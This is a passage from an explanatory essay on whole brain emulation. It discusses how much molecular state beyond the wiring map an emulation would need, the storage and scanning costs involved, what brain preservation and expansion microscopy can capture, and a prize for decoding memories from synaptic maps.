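The fly model built from synapse counts would not meet the minimum, because its neurons have no compartments and it cannot learn. But the minimum is a definition, not an experimental finding that each item is necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues say that how much detail is necessary remains an unresolved question that only experiments can answer. They propose collecting wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which properties improve a model's predictions.

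### How much storage extra detail would take

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, or 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole brain. The range covers single-compartment and five-compartment models. Together, the per-neuron and whole-brain figures imply a brain of about 70 million neurons.

The table below estimates how much data further state would add. The figures are only illustrative and assume 10,000 synapses per neuron and one byte per value, except for DNA marks, which take one bit each.

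| Additional state | Per neuron | Mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 channel settings for the whole cell and for each of 100 branches | 1 kilobyte | 0.07 terabytes |
| 12 hidden variables at every synapse, as in one version of Benna and Fusi's model | 120 kilobytes | 8.4 terabytes |
| 56 million possible methylation marks, the human number | 7 megabytes | 490 terabytes |
| 100 chemical concentrations in each of 100,000 compartments | 10 megabytes | 700 terabytes |
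| 1,000 protein and chemical concentrations in each of 100,000 compartments | 100 megabytes | 7,000 terabytes |

Learned channel settings would add less than a tenth to the existing estimate, but a full set of protein concentrations would multiply it by several thousand. The last two rows use the compartment numbers in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain. Dividing their totals by the 100 billion neurons they assume gives 80 kilobytes per neuron for a spiking model and 100 kilobytes for one with ion channels. The next level, metabolites, takes 10 megabytes per neuron, 100 times as much as the ion channel model.

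The largest figure in the table, a hundred megabytes per neuron, is less than 1% of the raw data from a scan. Images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), or 14 gigabytes per neuron. Running the model would be harder than storing it, because its changing values have to stay in fast memory. The graphics processors that Zanichelli and colleagues describe hold up to 288 gigabytes each, so 2 terabytes would fill seven of them and 7,000 terabytes would fill more than 24,000.

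Builders would also not have to measure every stored value, because a simulation could calculate most concentrations as it ran.

### Whether builders can reset or infer the rest

The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019), which promotes research on preserving brains, suggests that laboratory methods might already preserve the unique information in a human brain. An emulation made from such a brain would have to work without the original's electrical activity. Its builders would also have to supply any lasting properties that a scan could not read.

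There is good evidence that long-term memories survive the loss of brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation. The brain can fall electrically silent, but patients still have their long-term memories afterwards. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add that blocking protein production six or more days after training does not impair recall. An emulation can therefore probably restart the brain's activity from an ordinary state.

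A patient's synapses, ion channels and DNA marks are still there when the brain warms up, though, so the operation cannot show that any of them are dispensable. Dendritic spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the cells warm up, so something must preserve their locations. A map made while the tissue was cold could miss spines that the brain could still regrow.

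Inferring hidden properties from cell type would save an enormous amount of work. Studies of RNA have sorted the neurons of the mouse brain into a few thousand types, and researchers could record from examples of each. The difficulty is variation within a type. Suppose that firing thresholds within one type have a standard deviation of 3 mV, and that a prediction based on a cell's shape has a correlation of r with the true threshold. The typical remaining error is

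3 × √(1 − r²) mV

With r = 0.9, which would be an excellent prediction, the error is still 1.3 mV. With r = 0.99, it is 0.4 mV. The network may tolerate these errors if they reflect accidents of development, but if they reflect changes caused by experience, the prediction has removed the information the builders wanted to keep.

BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* presents the opposing view that changes in excitability and ion channels store memory in a different way that a connectome would not show. The changes it describes last from a fraction of a second to days, which is too short to preserve a childhood memory unless something keeps renewing them. The better reason for caution is that no experiment has yet reset the learned ion channel settings of engram cells without changing their synapses.

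### Mandelbaum's argument from chemistry

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is sceptical of emulation for a different reason. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, does not argue that neurons store memories internally. The argument concerns the chemicals that a wiring map omits:

1. A connectome is enough only if differences below the level of whole neurons make no psychological difference.
2. But they do make a difference. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence a whole circuit, and drugs can cause sleep or excitement without changing the wiring. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour.
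3. Either the mind depends on functional processes at this finer level, or consciousness requires the brain's biological material.
4. In the former case, builders would have to copy much more than the wiring, perhaps every molecule. In the latter, a computer model would not be conscious.

The second step is well supported, including by the worm experiments, which show that some signals between neurons bypass synapses. The argument is therefore strong against a plan to copy only the wiring, but much weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose ion-channel level of emulation already includes the effects of neuromodulators. Their finer levels add transmitters and proteins.

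An emulation may need to copy some molecular properties without copying every molecule. For example, it might need to represent where neurons release dopamine, how the dopamine spreads and which receptors respond, but not the position of each molecule. Similarly, *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* counts artificial hearts as duplicates because they share the properties that matter for a heart's function, although they are not made of heart tissue.

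Drugs also show why memory and mood may require different measurements. Sedation changes a person's state, but they have the same memories when the drug wears off. An emulation could start with ordinary dopamine levels and still recall the person's past. But if someone is unusually calm because their neurons have more of a certain receptor, the emulation would need as many of those receptors to have the right temperament.

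Mandelbaum also argues that a model without conscious feelings might lack desires and so never do anything. This argument depends on a theory of consciousness that Mandelbaum presents as a serious possibility but not as proven, and Mandelbaum does not conclude that uploading is impossible. But a model that reproduced the processes leading from hunger to eating should also reproduce the eating, whether or not it felt hungry.

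### Adding chemistry and recordings

Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student, argues that a wiring map is not enough. He wants to add what the McGovern Institute describes as the chemical signature of each connection and images of activity throughout a worm as it behaves. The chemical data could help a model represent what a synapse does, and the images would show whether the model was right.

The worm experiments support adding chemistry to what is copied. A preserved brain can supply that chemistry, but not recordings of its neurons' activity. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to solve this by using small animals to learn how structure and molecules determine a neuron's behaviour, then applying the rules they find to brains that nobody has recorded. The rules would have to work across species, which is uncertain because human and mouse ion channels respond at different voltages.

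Researchers who build models from wiring often want molecular data too. Philip Shiu, who led the fly model based on synapse counts, co-wrote a 2026 paper with Deng called *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, according to the Synthetic Neurobiology Group's *Davy Deng*. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student in the same MIT laboratory as Deng, told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what would be "good enough".

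### What fixation keeps and microscopes can read

To preserve a brain's structure, researchers pump a fixative, usually an aldehyde, through its blood vessels. Aldehydes link proteins together and hold them in place. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method in the survey's questions, researchers then add antifreeze chemicals and store the brain at a very low temperature.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that this method preserves the connectome and the shapes of non-neuronal cells. They also expect it to preserve the composition and distribution of proteins, fats, carbohydrates, RNA and DNA.

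| Possible carrier of state | After successful fixation | What imaging can read |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage, ion gradients and activity | Gone | Nothing |
| Connections and synapse sizes | Present | Both, at high resolution |
| Receptors and ion channels | Probably still in place | Selected kinds, with a label for each |
| RNA | Probably still in place | Selected sequences |
| Methyl groups on DNA | Probably still attached | Not shown by wiring scans |

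Assuming ideal conditions, the carriers most likely to hold lasting information are also the most likely to survive preservation. But when a person dies, blood flow usually stops well before preservation begins, and cells and synapses may already have deteriorated by then. Evidence is also mixed on how much aldehydes distort fine structure compared with rapid freezing.

An electron microscope shows membranes and dense patches of protein clearly, but usually not which receptors or channels are present. Expansion microscopy can show both structure and molecules. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which spreads the tissue's parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. They can then attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins.

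In 2025, Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used a version of expansion microscopy called LICONN to trace neurons in the mouse cortex and hippocampus. It distinguished details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth. Labels on the same tissue distinguished excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and revealed gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and are hard to find with an electron microscope.

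The team also trained a computer to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural images alone, and its predictions were accurate on images it had not seen. This supports the hope of inferring molecules from structure. But markers that occur at almost every synapse of one kind should be much easier to predict than the number of channels that learning has added to one branch.

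LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could scan the same volume in four years, or 80 machine-years. LICONN used a standard microscope, and faster designs could close the gap. Using more labels would slow the scan. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning costs rise in proportion to the number of staining rounds.

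Edward Boyden's Synthetic Neurobiology Group at MIT is working on a method that might identify proteins without a separate label for each one. The group's *Tools for mapping the molecules and structure of the brain* lists a 2026 paper on the principles of sequencing proteins inside expanded tissue. Identifying a channel protein would still not fully show how it behaved in the living cell, because chemical changes to the protein can alter the voltage at which it opens.

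### A prize for reading a memory

The Aspirational Neuroscience group offers $100,000 for decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize was still on offer in late 2025, when Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* released a recording of experts discussing the problem. The panel included Sven Dorkenwald, who led the study of paired synapses in the mouse visual cortex, according to The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*

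The group also rewards work that brings this goal closer. In 2019, the Brain Preservation Foundation planned to award four prizes of $25,000 a year for ten years. Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) records that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey, helped host a discussion of candidate papers for the 2025 prize.

A convincing test of whether brain maps record memories must rule out lucky guesses and general knowledge of the species. Suppose researchers train each of ten mice on one of four maze routes, chosen at random, and give another team only the brain maps. That team would guess all ten routes correctly by chance about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Success would show that the maps contained information about the routes, but the ten choices amount to only 20 bits, and other memories might still depend on something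 the maps omit.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because the map might lack the memory or the team might not know how to read it. Emulation could be easier than decoding in this respect. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulation needs the right components and rules for how they interact, but not an understanding of what each circuit represents. If the components and rules were accurate enough, an emulated mouse could follow its learned route even if nobody could decode the route from its synapses.
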